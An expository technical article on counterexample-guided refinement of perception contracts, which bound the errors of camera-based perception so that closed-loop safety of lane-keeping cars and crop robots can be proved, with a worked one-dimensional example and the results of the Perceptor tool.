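# Counterexample-guided refinement of perception contracts for closed-loop safety

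## The closed loop, the perception contract and the refinement loop

Counterexample-guided refinement of perception contracts is a family of methods for proving that a vehicle or robot that steers by camera will stay safe. It belongs to formal verification, the part of computer science that uses mathematical proof, not just testing, to show that a system meets a stated requirement. A perception contract is a bound on the errors of the software that turns camera images into measurements such as "0.4 metres left of the lane centre". Finding a usable bound usually takes several attempts. Engineers fit a bound to data, try to prove the vehicle safe under it, and use each failed proof to decide what to change.

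Much of the founding work comes from Sayan Mitra and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) bounded the perception of a lane-keeping car and a crop-scouting robot in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) named the perception contract and gave it a theory in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to a landing aircraft and a racing drone in *Refining Perception Contracts*. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) describe verifying vision-based systems as "largely open", although tools now exist for neural controllers that receive the exact state.

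### A car that steers by camera

Lane keeping is the standard example. In the version Astorga and colleagues use, the car drives at about 2.8 metres per second in a lane 4 metres wide and adjusts its steering every 0.05 seconds. Its state x consists of its position along the road, its position across the road and its heading.

At each step a camera takes an image. The image depends on the state, but also on the environment parameters e: the light, the road surface, the style of the lane markings, rain or fog. A neural network called LaneNet picks out the pixels that belong to lane markings, and ordinary code fits curves to those pixels and derives two numbers, the car's offset from the lane centre and the angle between its heading and the lane. This whole chain, from the camera to the two numbers, is the perception module, written o(x, e). The controller then computes a steering angle from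 the two numbers, and the dynamics (here a textbook model that treats the car as a bicycle) give the next state. Folding the controller and the dynamics into a single function f gives

x(t+1) = f(x(t), o(x(t), e)).

The loop is closed because each estimate changes the steering, the steering changes the car's position, and the position changes the next image. Suppose the car is one metre off centre and parallel to the lane. The controller adds the heading error to arctan(0.45 × offset / speed), so with an exact estimate it steers by about nine degrees, and the car ends the step roughly two centimetres closer to the centre. If the estimate puts the car on the wrong side of the centre line, the controller steers it towards the edge instead. Errors can therefore compound from step to step, so good average accuracy on test images is not enough to show that the car is safe.

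### Why perception has no specification

Proving software correct requires specifying what it should output for each input. This is straightforward for the controller and the dynamics, which are short formulas, but not for the perception module, whose input is an image. Nobody can write down which images a camera might record when the car is one metre off centre, in every light and on every road. Hsieh and colleagues call the correctness of such networks "hard if not impossible to specify". Existing verifiers for neural networks can show that an output barely moves under small changes to a given image, but fog or a low sun can change the image substantially. Li and colleagues add that complete perception pipelines, such as the one in their landing system, are well beyond what those verifiers can handle.

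A proof about the closed loop still needs a substitute for the camera, because every component in the loop has to be analysable (*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, 2025). One option is to train a network that generates an image for each state and to verify the loop with that network in place of the camera. The guarantee then extends to the real system only as far as the generated images are faithful, as Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge.

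Perception contracts do not refer to images. Hsieh and colleagues observe that a lane is hard to define in pixels, but that the car as a whole has an obvious requirement to stay in its lane. They work backwards from that requirement to the errors that the car's perception may make.

### Safety requirements, invariants and reachable sets

The safety requirement is a set R of states in which the system must stay. For the car, R contains every state with an offset of at most 2 metres.

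The system can be in R now and leave it at the next step. For example, a car one centimetre inside the lane boundary and pointing 40 degrees outwards can steer by at most 35 degrees, so its front wheels still point 5 degrees outwards and it crosses the boundary within one step, even with perfect perception. A proof therefore needs a stronger condition than being in R, and there are two common ways to get one.

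An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains all the initial states and that the system cannot leave in one step. If such a set lies inside R, the system is safe for all time, and the proof only has to examine single steps. Astorga and colleagues build their invariant from the quantity V = √(offset² + heading error²), with the offset in metres and the angle in radians. The car starts at most 1.2 metres from the centre with a heading error of at most 15 degrees, so V starts at 1.23 or less. If no step increases V, the car never gets further than 1.23 metres from the centre.

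A reachable set is the set of all states that the system can be in at a given time. Tools usually compute a larger set that contains it, step by step, and check whether that larger set lies inside R. If it does, the system is safe up to that time. Otherwise the check is inconclusive, because the system may never reach the states outside R. Reachable sets suit manoeuvres that end, such as the landing that Li and colleagues study, where R is a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway.

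### The contract and its two conditions

A perception contract is a map M that assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates. For example, if the true offset is 1 metre, M might permit any estimate between 0.7 and 1.3 metres. Li and colleagues define the contract relative to three sets: the initial states X₀, a larger set S of covered states, and the covered environments E′. M must meet two conditions.

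- **Conformance:** for every state x in S and every environment e in E′, the real estimate o(x, e) lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** if the perception module gives way to an arbitrary choice from M(x) at every step, every run that starts in X₀ stays in R.

Given an inductive invariant I, correctness reduces to a single-step check that, for every x in I and every estimate y in M(x), the next state f(x, y) is also in I. Astorga and colleagues equivalently write the contract as a logical formula over pairs of true and estimated values.

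Widening M(x) can only help conformance, because a larger set covers more of the module's real outputs, but it can only hurt correctness, because the controller might have to act on each added estimate. Hsieh and colleagues point to two extremes. If M(x) is the set of all conceivable estimates, conformance is trivial and the contract is useless for proving safety. If M(x) contains exactly what the module outputs, conformance is also perfect, but the contract is as opaque as the module itself.

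For a fixed invariant I, the contract M has a lower and an upper limit in each state x. The lower limit is the set of estimates that the module actually produces in x across the covered environments, and the upper limit is the set of estimates from which the next step stays in I. A contract exists exactly when the lower limit is a subset of the upper limit in every state of I, so if the module produces even one estimate outside the upper limit in such a state, no choice of M will work. Both limits are hard to write down (the upper one may be too intricate for any simple formula), so in practice one looks for a simple M between them. The room between the limits also varies from state to state. A car in the middle of its lane and parallel to it can tolerate a much larger error without leaving the lane than a car near the edge can, and a single error bound for all states would not make use of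 that extra tolerance.

The conditions also differ in how they can be established. Correctness involves only f and M, both of which are explicit, so a solver can prove it. Conformance involves the real module, which can be sampled but not formally verified, so in practice it is measured as the fraction of sampled estimates that fall inside M. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) describes contracts as methods that *assume* a bound on accuracy. Safety can depend on whether that bound holds. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) used contracts in reverse while a simulated car was driving. They inferred from each estimate the set of states that could have produced it, and had the car act on the riskiest. This prevented safety violations in 33 of 45 runs that had previously ended in one. They attribute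 the other 12 to places where their data-fitted bound did not hold for the real module.

### Why a contract proves safety

Li and colleagues prove that the two conditions are enough if S also contains every state that the real system can reach from X₀ in the environments E′. In that case, if M is a contract for X₀, S and E′, the real system, with its real perception module, stays in R from every initial state in X₀ and in every environment in E′.

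Reach(t) is the set of states that the system can be in at time t when its estimates are arbitrary choices from M. The proof uses induction over time to show that the real state x(t) always lies in Reach(t).

1. At time 0 the real state is an initial state, and Reach(0) contains all of those.
2. Suppose x(t) lies in Reach(t). By the premise x(t) also lies in S, so conformance applies, and the real estimate o(x(t), e) is one of the estimates in M(x(t)). The real next state is therefore one of the states that the system with M can move to, which places x(t+1) in Reach(t+1).

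Correctness means that Reach(t) lies in R at all times, so the real state does too. The argument doesn't require e to be constant, so the light may change during the drive as long as e stays within E′.

The premise requires the contract to hold on every state that the real system can reach, but the purpose of the analysis is to find those states. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this "may seem circular", and answer that S can be a very crude overestimate of those states. For example, one can fit M over the full width of the lane and then use it to prove that the car stays within 1.23 metres of the centre.

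That answer still leaves the premise to be justified. The premise holds if the reachable sets computed with M all lie inside S, the set of states on which M was fitted. The real car starts in S, so its first estimate obeys M and its next state lies in the computed set for time 1. That set is also inside S, so the same reasoning applies at each later step. Each step uses conformance only in a state already shown to be in S. If the computed set leaves S at some time, the argument holds only up to that time, because the contract is an extrapolation outside S. The engineer then has to collect data from more states or find a tighter M. The comparison is unnecessary with an inductive invariant, because Miao and colleagues require conformance throughout the invariant and correctness keeps the system inside it.

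*Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) had earlier resolved the same circularity for linear dynamics, using an algebraic condition. It assumes that the perception error is at most b at the training points and grows by at most L per metre of distance from them, out to a radius r. Under the controller, each metre of error pushes the car off course by at most g metres, on top of a deviation a that would occur anyway. Deviation increases error, which increases deviation further, but if L × g is below 1, the total deviation is at most (a + g·b) / (1 − L·g). If this bound does not exceed r, the car never leaves the region where its error bound is valid. For example, suppose a = 0.5 metres, b = 0.1 metres, g = 1 and r = 1 metre. With L = 0.3, the deviation is at most 0.86 metres and the guarantee holds, but with L = 0.6 the formula gives 1.5 metres, which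 exceeds r. In the paper's simulations, controllers designed without this condition drove the system away from the training data until perception failed, while controllers designed with it stayed close. L is itself estimated from samples, so here too the proof depends on a measured property of the perception module.

### The refinement loop

The first fitted contract often fails the correctness check. The next step follows the pattern of two older schemes from program verification and synthesis.

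*Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) presents CEGAR, a method that tries to verify a system using a coarse model of it. The model permits everything the real system can do and more, so a proof for the model also holds for the system. If the proof fails, CEGAR checks whether the real system can produce the counterexample. If it can, CEGAR reports the counterexample. Otherwise, CEGAR refines the model to exclude the counterexample and tries again.

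*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) formally defines counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). In CEGIS, a learner proposes a candidate that fits the examples collected so far. A verifier either accepts the candidate or returns an example that rules it out, and the learner accounts for that example in its next proposal.

For perception contracts, one round of the loop has four steps.

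1. **Fit.** Run the perception module on sampled states and environments, record its estimates beside the true values, and choose an M that contains them, or a required fraction of them.
2. **Check.** Put M in the place of the perception module and try to prove that the closed loop stays in R. If the proof succeeds, the loop stops, and the initial states and environments that it covers are the certified region.
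3. **Diagnose.** If the proof fails, examine the counterexample: a state, an estimate, a trajectory or a set of initial states for which the check with M fails. The real system may be able to produce the failure. If it cannot, because only the slack in M or in the computed reachable set permits it, the counterexample is spurious.
4. **Change** something, and go back to fitting or checking.

A round of refinement can change the shape of the contract M. M can exclude the offending estimate, as in the learner of Astorga and colleagues, or follow the data more closely on smaller pieces of the state space. Neither change weakens the final claim, provided that M still contains the module's real outputs. A round can also change the states covered, either by splitting the initial states into smaller groups and checking each separately or by dropping some of them. It can also reduce the environments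 covered. Li and colleagues do this by shrinking the set of permitted environments around a nominal environment, a reference setting of light or fog in which at least one initial state leads to a safe run. Dropping states or environments makes the proof easier because the claim then covers less.

Finally, a round can change the invariant or the controller. Astorga and colleagues had to change the invariant for the lane-keeping car. Their original invariant did not allow V to increase at any step. But when the car is two centimetres to the right of the centre line, a three-centimetre error can put its estimated position on the left. The controller then steers right and V increases, although the car is far from the lane boundary. No contract that includes such an estimate can satisfy that invariant. They relaxed it so that V may increase as long as it stays below a threshold, which they set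 to 1 in some of their experiments. Since V could already start as high as 1.23, the car's guaranteed distance from the lane boundary stayed the same, and small errors near the centre no longer ruled out a contract.

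## A complete run on a one-dimensional example

Take an invented car whose state is a single number, its offset x from the lane centre in metres. At each step the perception module produces an estimate ŷ of the offset, and the controller moves the car sideways by half that estimate:

x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.5 ŷ(t).

With perfect estimates the offset would halve at every step. The only environment parameter is glare e, which runs from 0 (none, the nominal environment) to 1 (a low sun straight into the lens). The estimate is ŷ = x + d, and the error d obeys

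|d| ≤ 0.2 + 0.4|x| + 2e.

So the module can be off by up to 20 centimetres in the middle of the lane without glare. The possible error grows by 40 centimetres per metre of offset and by 2 metres in full glare. The car starts with |x| ≤ 0.5, and the safety requirement R is |x| ≤ 0.8.

A real engineer would have only samples of d, not its formula. We assume for now that the samples are dense enough to find the largest possible error in any range of offsets and glare.

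### Four rounds of halving the glare

The contract M(x) permits every estimate within r metres of the true offset, where r is the same in every state. This is cruder than the contracts of Li and colleagues, whose radius varies with the state, but it reduces each round to one number.

The engineer fits r over |x| ≤ 1, a region somewhat larger than R. The largest error there occurs at the edge of the region in the strongest glare still covered. Writing ē for that glare limit,

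r = 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 + 2ē = 0.6 + 2ē.

The contract check replaces the module with an arbitrary error of magnitude at most r. If the offset has magnitude at most b now, it has magnitude at most 0.5b + 0.5r after the next step. Repeating this from b = 0.5 gives the reachable set at each step, which is the interval from −b to b. Each step halves the gap between b and r, so b approaches r without reaching it. The check therefore passes exactly when r is at most 0.8.

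The first attempt covers all glare up to 1. After each failure the engineer halves the glare limit and fits again. The table lists these rounds, followed by three possible responses to the fourth failure.

| Round | Glare limit | Fitted over offsets up to | Radius r | Bound on the offset after steps 1, 2, 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.55 | fails at step 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.05 | fails at step 1 |
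| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.8, 0.95 | fails at step 2 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.675, 0.7625, 0.806 | fails at step 3 |
| 5, halving again | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.725 | 0.613, 0.669, 0.697 | passes, offset below 0.725 |
| 5, refitting | 0.125 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.645, 0.718, 0.754 | passes, offset below 0.79 |
| 5, splitting (start at 0) | 0.125 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.425, 0.638, 0.744 | fails at step 5 |

### Three responses to the fourth failure

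Halving the glare limit once more works, and the certified region is then every start with |x| ≤ 0.5 and every glare up to 0.0625. Part of the lost range is due to halving the limit at each step. With r fitted over |x| ≤ 1, any limit ē up to 0.1 would have passed, because r = 0.6 + 2ē is then at most 0.8. Trying the midpoint between 0.0625 and 0.125 would give r = 0.7875 and a proof for glare up to about 0.094.

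A better option is to refit the contract over a smaller state region. The contract of round 4 did not prove that the car stays within 0.8 metres, but it proved that the car stays within 0.85, because its radius covers every error that the module makes at offsets up to 1 and the bound computed with it never exceeds 0.85. The real car therefore never enters the strip between 0.85 and 1, so the errors that the module would make there don't matter. Fitting over |x| ≤ 0.85 instead gives r = 0.2 + 0.34 + 0.25 = 0.79, and the check passes without any reduction in glare. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a similar step in CEGAR, where a spurious counterexample leads to splitting a coarse state into the part that the system can reach and the part that it cannot.

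Splitting the initial states does not help here. Even from the most favourable start, x = 0, the bound takes the values 0.425, 0.638, 0.744, 0.797 and 0.823, exceeding 0.8 at the fifth step. Wherever the car starts, the computed interval widens towards ±0.85, because its limit depends only on the radius. Splitting can help when the failure depends on the initial state, as in a manoeuvre that ends before the initial state's effect has faded.

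After each failure, Li and colleagues' 2023 algorithm splits the initial states and shrinks the environment, but keeps the fitted state region fixed. If it halved the environment each time, it would finish this example at 0.0625, and the splits would not have helped. It reports the car as unsafe only when an entire computed set lies outside R, which never happens here because every interval contains the lane centre. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, prove stability instead of safety and shrink only the environment. They restrict the fit to a region of interest, because the radius over the whole state space can become too large for any proof, but they choose that region only once, at the start.

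### Which failures were real

In this example it is possible to work out what the car itself can do, because the error bound is known. Put the true bound on d in place of r. An offset of at most b becomes at most

0.5b + 0.5(0.2 + 0.4b + 2ē) = 0.7b + 0.1 + ē.

This sequence converges to b = (0.1 + ē)/0.3, the solution of b = 0.7b + 0.1 + ē. If ē is above 0.05, this limit exceeds the starting bound of 0.5, so the bound increases towards it. The car stays in R if (0.1 + ē)/0.3 ≤ 0.8, which means ē ≤ 0.14.

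The same limit on ē follows from how much error the car can tolerate. From offset x, an error of size 1.6 − |x| can bring the next offset to exactly 0.8, the edge of R. The car therefore tolerates 1.6 metres of error at the lane centre but only 0.8 metres at the edge of R, the same pattern that Astorga and colleagues describe for the real lane-keeping car. The module's error is at most 0.2 + 2ē at the centre and 0.52 + 2ē at the edge. The edge gives the tighter constraint, 0.52 + 2ē ≤ 0.8, so ē can again be at most 0.14. For a car with a heading as well as an offset, the tolerance no longer has such a simple formula. Hsieh, Li and colleagues used an optimisation solver to compute it separately for each cell of a grid of offsets and headings in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*.

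At a glare limit of 0.125 the exact bound is 0.225/0.3 = 0.75, so the failure in round 4 was spurious. The counterexample's first step moves the car from 0.5 to 0.675, which requires an error of 0.85 metres at an offset of 0.5, but the module's error there is at most 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.65 metres. The contract allowed the larger error only because it applied the worst error at offset 1 to every state.

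The failure at 0.25 was different. The exact bound is 0.35/0.3, or about 1.17, and a run of two steps is enough to leave R:

1. The car is at 0.5 and the module errs by −0.9, the largest error it can make there. The estimate is −0.4, so the controller moves the car outwards to 0.7.
2. At 0.7 the largest error is −0.98. The estimate is −0.28 and the car moves to 0.84.

Both errors are within the module's range, so the counterexample is real if the module's errors actually reach their bound with the same sign twice in a row. A module whose errors tend to alternate in sign might never produce this sequence. Only a test of the real module at those two offsets in that glare would show whether it does. Under the same assumption, the failures in rounds 1 and 2 were also real. Each of the first three halvings therefore followed a real failure, although the third, from 0.25 to 0.125, went slightly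 past the exact limit of 0.14. The fourth, from 0.125 to 0.0625, followed a spurious failure and excluded only glare that the car could have handled.

### Refitting until the region stops shrinking

The successful refit used the region |x| ≤ 0.85, and it proved that the car stays within 0.79. Nothing prevents a further refit over |x| ≤ 0.79. In general, if s is the size of the current region and the glare limit is 0.125, the next radius, and hence the next region, is

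0.2 + 0.4s + 0.25 = 0.45 + 0.4s.

Starting from 1, this gives 0.85, 0.79, 0.766, 0.7564 and so on, converging to 0.75, the exact bound derived above. Each refit multiplies the distance from that bound by 0.4, so it shrinks from 0.25 to 0.1, 0.04 and 0.016. A single radius for all states still overstates the errors in the middle of the lane, but this does not loosen the final bound, because only the error at the edge of the region determines how far out the car can go.

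The factor of 0.4 is the product L × g from Dean and colleagues' condition. L, the growth of the error per metre of offset, is 0.4, and g is 1 because a constant error of one metre eventually pushes the car one metre off centre. Once the effect of the starting offset has faded, their formula gives the same bound, (0.2 + 2ē)/(1 − 0.4). If the error grew by a metre or more per metre of offset, no region would contain the reachable set computed from it, and refitting could not begin.

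The first region has to be large enough even when the error grows by only 0.4 per metre. At a glare limit of 0.25, the radius r is 1.1 and the computed set leaves |x| ≤ 1 at the third step, so the contract is unreliable after that. If the first region is |x| ≤ 1.5 instead, r is 1.3 and the set stays inside the region, but the refits converge to 1.17, which is still outside R. Refitting cannot remove a real failure, but any glare limit below 0.14 passes after enough rounds. A limit of 0.139, for instance, takes five fits.

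Miao and colleagues require conformance only on the invariant set, so a shortcut for this car is to guess that |x| ≤ 0.8 is invariant and fit the contract there. The radius is r = 0.52 + 2ē, and from an offset of 0.8 the next offset is at most 0.4 + 0.5r. This bound is at most 0.8 exactly when ē ≤ 0.14, so one fit and a single-step check recover the entire safe range. The guess works because R itself is invariant. The lane-keeping car of the previous section can be inside its lane and already bound to leave it, so its engineers would first have to find a smaller invariant set. Repeated refitting finds one automatically.

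One could also give the contract two radii, one for small offsets and one for large, but whether this helps depends on where the cut between them lies. With a glare limit of 0.125 and a cut at 0.5, the inner radius is 0.65 and the outer is still 0.85. The bound takes the values 0.575, 0.713, 0.781 and 0.816, so the check fails one step later than before. With a cut at 0.8, the inner radius is 0.77, the car never reaches the outer zone, and the proof succeeds. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, use a search algorithm to place these cuts. For a simulated car climbing a hill, going from two regions to seven reduced the total width of the reachable sets from 9.8 to 4.4, but verification time rose from about 116 hours to 256.

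### If the samples miss the largest errors

All of these proofs relied on r covering the largest error in the fitted region. Engineers often require the contract to contain only a set fraction of the samples; Li and colleagues aimed for 90% in their landing study. Suppose the engineer here does the same, with a glare limit of 0.15, samples spread evenly over |x| ≤ 1 and over the permitted glare, and errors that always reach their bound. The radius that contains 90% of the samples is about 0.745, whereas containing all of them takes 0.9. With the smaller radius, the check passes and the loop certifies the limit of 0.15. This is above the exact limit of 0.14, and in constant glare of 0.15 the car can leave R at the seventh step.

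The contract left out a tenth of the samples, all from offsets beyond 0.6 metres and glare above 0.07, which is where a car leaving the lane would be. Errors confined to a much smaller set of states can also cause failure. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) constructs a one-dimensional system that is unstable without control. Its designers characterised its perception on an interval, and that perception is imperfect only around a single point there. The start and the reference trajectory both lie inside the interval, but the error at that point still drives the system out.

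## Tightening a contract against a given invariant

In the one-dimensional example, the engineer responded to each failed check by changing the glare limit or the region of the fit. An engineer who already has an invariant can change the contract instead. A failed check then identifies a state and an estimate that the contract should not have permitted there, and the next contract excludes that estimate for that state. Astorga and colleagues automated this loop in a tool called Perceptor and tested it in simulation on the lane-keeping car and on a robot that drives between rows of crops.

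### How Perceptor works

Perceptor starts from an invariant and a proof that the car never leaves it when the controller receives exact measurements. Miao and colleagues make the same assumption for their runtime correction. If the car could leave the invariant even with exact measurements, a contract might have to forbid the perception module from outputting them in some states.

The other input is a set of recorded pairs, each containing the car's true offset and heading when the camera took an image and the module's estimate of both from that image. The optimisation solver Gurobi checks each pair in advance and labels it positive if the controller can act on the estimate without breaking the invariant, and negative otherwise.

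A learner then builds a decision tree, which is a nested series of yes-or-no tests that ends in "permitted" or "not permitted". Ordinary decision-tree learners may stop splitting a branch once most of its examples share a label. Perceptor's learner continues until all of them do, so the tree classifies every example correctly. The tree is the candidate contract, and Gurobi checks whether the following formula holds for all values of its variables:

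C(p, ŷ) ∧ Inv(p, ℓ, u) ∧ u′ = g(ŷ) ⇒ Inv(p, ℓ, u′)

Here p stands for the true offset and heading, and ŷ for the estimate. C(p, ŷ) means that the contract permits ŷ when the truth is p. The controller g computes a new steering command u′ from the estimate alone, and u′ replaces the old command u. The latent variables ℓ are quantities that the module doesn't estimate, such as the car's speed. For the lane-keeping car, Inv(p, ℓ, u′) means that a step with command u′ does not increase V, the combined measure of true offset and heading error.

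Because the formula must hold for every ℓ, a contract can exclude an estimate that is harmless at the moment. Astorga and colleagues show a car in the rightmost lane of a three-lane road, pointing towards the middle lane. LaneNet detects only two lanes and places the car in the left one, so the car keeps its heading instead of steering right. Keeping its heading preserves the invariant at low speed but not at higher speed, so a contract for the whole range of speeds has to exclude the estimate.

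If the formula holds, Perceptor returns the contract. Otherwise, Gurobi returns values that violate it. Perceptor takes the pair (p, ŷ) from those values, labels it negative and adds it to the examples. The learner then builds a new tree. The recorded positive pairs remain among the examples, so tightening the contract never removes a safe estimate that the module produced. Astorga and colleagues call the procedure an instance of CEGIS.

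### One round on the lane-keeping car

Perceptor divides the possible offsets and headings into regions and runs the loop separately in each. In one region, the car is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre and points 0.10 to 0.16 radians (about 6 to 9 degrees) back towards it. The threshold ρ below which V may increase is 1 here. The following round is invented, but uses the real controller and dynamics.

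1. Suppose that all the recorded pairs in the region are positive. The simplest tree that classifies them correctly permits every estimate.
2. Gurobi looks for a violation and finds one. The car is 1.1 metres left of the centre and points 0.13 radians towards it, so V is 1.108. The estimate is 0.4 metres and 0.30 radians.
3. The controller acts as if the car were returning to the centre too steeply. It steers about 13.5 degrees to the left, and the car ends the step 1.5 centimetres further out. V rises to 1.120, which breaks the invariant.
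4. The learner receives this pair as a negative example. It needs a test that separates the pair from the recorded ones, such as a limit on the sum of the two errors. That sum is 0.7 + 0.17 = 0.87 here, with metres and radians simply added together.

The published contract for this region contains such a limit. Let a be the error in the offset and b the error in the heading, both counted as positive when they make the car steer further outwards. The contract then amounts to three rules:

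- If a + b is below 0.163, it permits the estimate provided that b is below 0.132.
- If a + b is between 0.163 and 0.415, it permits the estimate only if the true offset exceeds the sum of the true and estimated headings towards the centre by at least 0.859.
- If a + b is 0.415 or more, it never permits the estimate.

The contract sets no limit on errors that make the car steer towards the centre. This is correct for a single step, because even full steering lock towards the centre reduces V everywhere in the region. A contract that permits all estimates within some radius of the truth would have to limit the harmless errors as tightly as the dangerous ones.

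### When the solver finds only false counterexamples

Gurobi approximates trigonometric functions and rounds numbers, so it sometimes returns a pair that the contract already excludes. These false counterexamples differ from spurious ones, which the contract permits. Perceptor uses a second solver, Z3, to detect the false ones.

If Gurobi returns only false counterexamples, Perceptor accepts the contract. Astorga and colleagues acknowledge that this does not technically prove the contract safe, and suggest more powerful verification techniques as future work. They do not say how many contracts Perceptor accepted this way, so the number of regions with a contract is an upper limit on the number with a proof.

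### When a contract can exist

Let Γ be the set of all pairs (p, ŷ) that preserve the invariant for every value of the latent variables. Γ is the upper limit on any contract, and the positive recorded pairs, which all lie in Γ, take the place of the lower limit. The loop can succeed only if some formula in the chosen logic defines a subset of Γ that contains all the positive recorded pairs.

Perceptor's formulas combine upper and lower limits on sums and differences of a few variables. The 2D version uses the errors in offset and heading, while the 4D version uses the true and estimated values of offset and heading.

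The one-dimensional car shows how the choice matters. Its position after a step is x − 0.5ŷ, the error is d = ŷ − x, and the invariant is |x| ≤ 0.8. Suppose the data contain an error of 1.2 metres at the lane centre. The car moves to −0.6, which is within the invariant, so the pair (x, d) = (0, 1.2) is positive. A contract that can test only the error must then permit 1.2 metres everywhere, including at x = −0.8, where the car would move to −1.0. The solver returns (−0.8, 1.2) as a counterexample, and the contract can separate the two pairs only if it can also test x.

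With 4D features, a suitable contract exists in nearly every case. If a step on a recorded pair keeps the car strictly inside the invariant, so does a step on any pair close enough to it. The union of tiny boxes, one around each recorded pair, is therefore a valid contract. The 4D logic can express it because a box is an upper and a lower limit on each of the four variables. Such a contract would overfit the data and exclude almost every new estimate. Perceptor's learner instead tends towards small trees because it picks the most informative test at each split. Whether a contract generalises therefore depends on the learner's inductive bias and has to be tested on new images.

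One could also look for Γ directly, without data. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method for an aircraft following a taxiway centre line. The method models the system as a finite set of states and transitions, lets the perception module output anything, and computes the weakest assumption on the outputs that keeps the aircraft safe. It doesn't need an existing network, so the assumption can serve as a requirement for training one. Perceptor's approach suits continuous systems, where the weakest assumption may have no usable formula and an engineer needs only enough of it to cover one particular module.

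If some of the recorded pairs are negative, no contract that excludes them can cover everything the module does. Astorga and colleagues call a region safe if all its recorded pairs are positive, and unsafe otherwise. In an unsafe region they look for a contract that contains all the positive pairs and none of the negative ones. The real module violates this contract, because it produced the negative estimates in the data. For example, near the edge of the road, with the camera facing away from the lane centre, LaneNet often fails and the controller drives the car off the road. A contract for such a region specifies what a better module would have to achieve, but does not show that the present car is safe there.

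### Relaxing the invariant

The invariant for the lane-keeping car is

V(next) ≤ max(V(now), ρ).

With ρ = 0, even a small error near the lane centre can break the invariant, because it can put the estimated position on the wrong side of the centre line. If the car is parallel to the lane and the module estimates its heading correctly, the largest tolerable error towards the wrong side equals the car's offset from the centre line. The tolerance therefore shrinks as the car approaches the centre, where it is in the least danger. At the centre, V is zero and must stay zero, so the only acceptable estimates are those that produce no steering.

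Hsieh and colleagues met this problem in their 2022 paper. They liken a controller with a fixed perception error to one that receives rounded measurements, which is known to be unable to settle exactly on its target. When they replaced V with the offset alone, the failures spread into a band along the whole centre line. They then tried an invariant that required only V ≤ 1.27, and the failures around the centre disappeared. The failures at large offsets with the car pointing outwards remained, because the car really was in danger there.

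Setting ρ above zero has the same effect. For a car that starts with V at most 1.27, Hsieh and colleagues' second invariant is the same as setting ρ to 1.27. Any ρ up to 2 still keeps the car in its lane, because the offset never exceeds V. A larger ρ permits more estimates but gives a weaker guarantee about how closely the car follows the centre.

V has another weakness that relaxing it does not fix. It adds the squares of metres and radians, so a car at the lane centre pointing 50 degrees away from the lane has a V of only 0.87. The recorded pairs cover headings up to 15 degrees. With ρ = 1, a contract can let the car turn past 15 degrees without breaking the invariant, and Perceptor has neither data nor a contract for those states. The theorem behind perception contracts requires the module to obey the contract in every state the car can reach. To apply it to the lane-keeping car, an engineer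 would need data from larger headings, or an invariant that also limits the heading.

### Results for the car and the crop robot

For the lane-keeping car, Astorga and colleagues recorded 24,144 pairs. They spread the states evenly over offsets up to 1.2 metres and headings up to 15 degrees, and used roads with two, four and six lanes by day and at dawn. They divided the states into 40 regions. To test the contracts, they simulated 800 drives of 20 seconds with LaneNet in the loop, each producing at least 400 pairs.

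The crop robot drives at 0.2 metres per second between rows of plants 0.76 metres apart. It must stay within 0.38 metres of the middle and within 30 degrees of the row direction, because at steeper angles the camera faces the plants and perception fails. Its network is a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and its controller and dynamics also differ from the car's. The 7,733 data pairs came from five simulated fields and were divided into 25 regions. The test used 400 runs of 10 seconds each.

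Each cell in the table gives the figure for safe regions first and unsafe regions second. The authors use "precision" to mean the share of test pairs that a contract classifies correctly, meaning it permits pairs that preserve the invariant and excludes the rest.

| System and ρ | Features | Regions solved | Average rounds | Seconds per region | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 2.8 m/s, ρ = 0 | 2D | 18 of 22; 13 of 18 | 15.8; 11.2 | 577; 378 | 90.4; 90.7 |
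| Car at 2.8 m/s, ρ = 0 | 4D | 19 of 22; 12 of 18 | 31.0; 29.0 | 1,035; 962 | 91.6; 53.6 |
| Car at 2.8 m/s, ρ = 1 | 2D | 30 of 30; 8 of 10 | 5.7; 10.5 | 72; 175 | 99.9; 79.6 |
| Car at 2.8 m/s, ρ = 1 | 4D | 26 of 30; 7 of 10 | 8.3; 11.4 | 97; 100 | 99.9; 88.6 |
| Car at 2.5–3.0 m/s, ρ = 1 | 2D | 28 of 30; 8 of 10 | 9.5; 27.5 | 252; 664 | not given |
| Car at 2.5–3.0 m/s, ρ = 1 | 4D | 30 of 30; 10 of 10 | 14.9; 29.5 | 321; 872 | not given |
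| Crop robot, ρ = 1 | 2D | 14 of 14; 4 of 11 | 4.2; 61.5 | 5; 257 | 100; 83.3 |
| Crop robot, ρ = 1 | 4D | 14 of 14; 11 of 11 | 3.2; 45.8 | 3; 1,110 | 100; 99.5 |

(For the 4D contracts at constant speed with ρ = 1, the authors' text gives 30 of 30 safe regions. Their table gives 26, which agrees with a total of 33 of 40 that they report later.)

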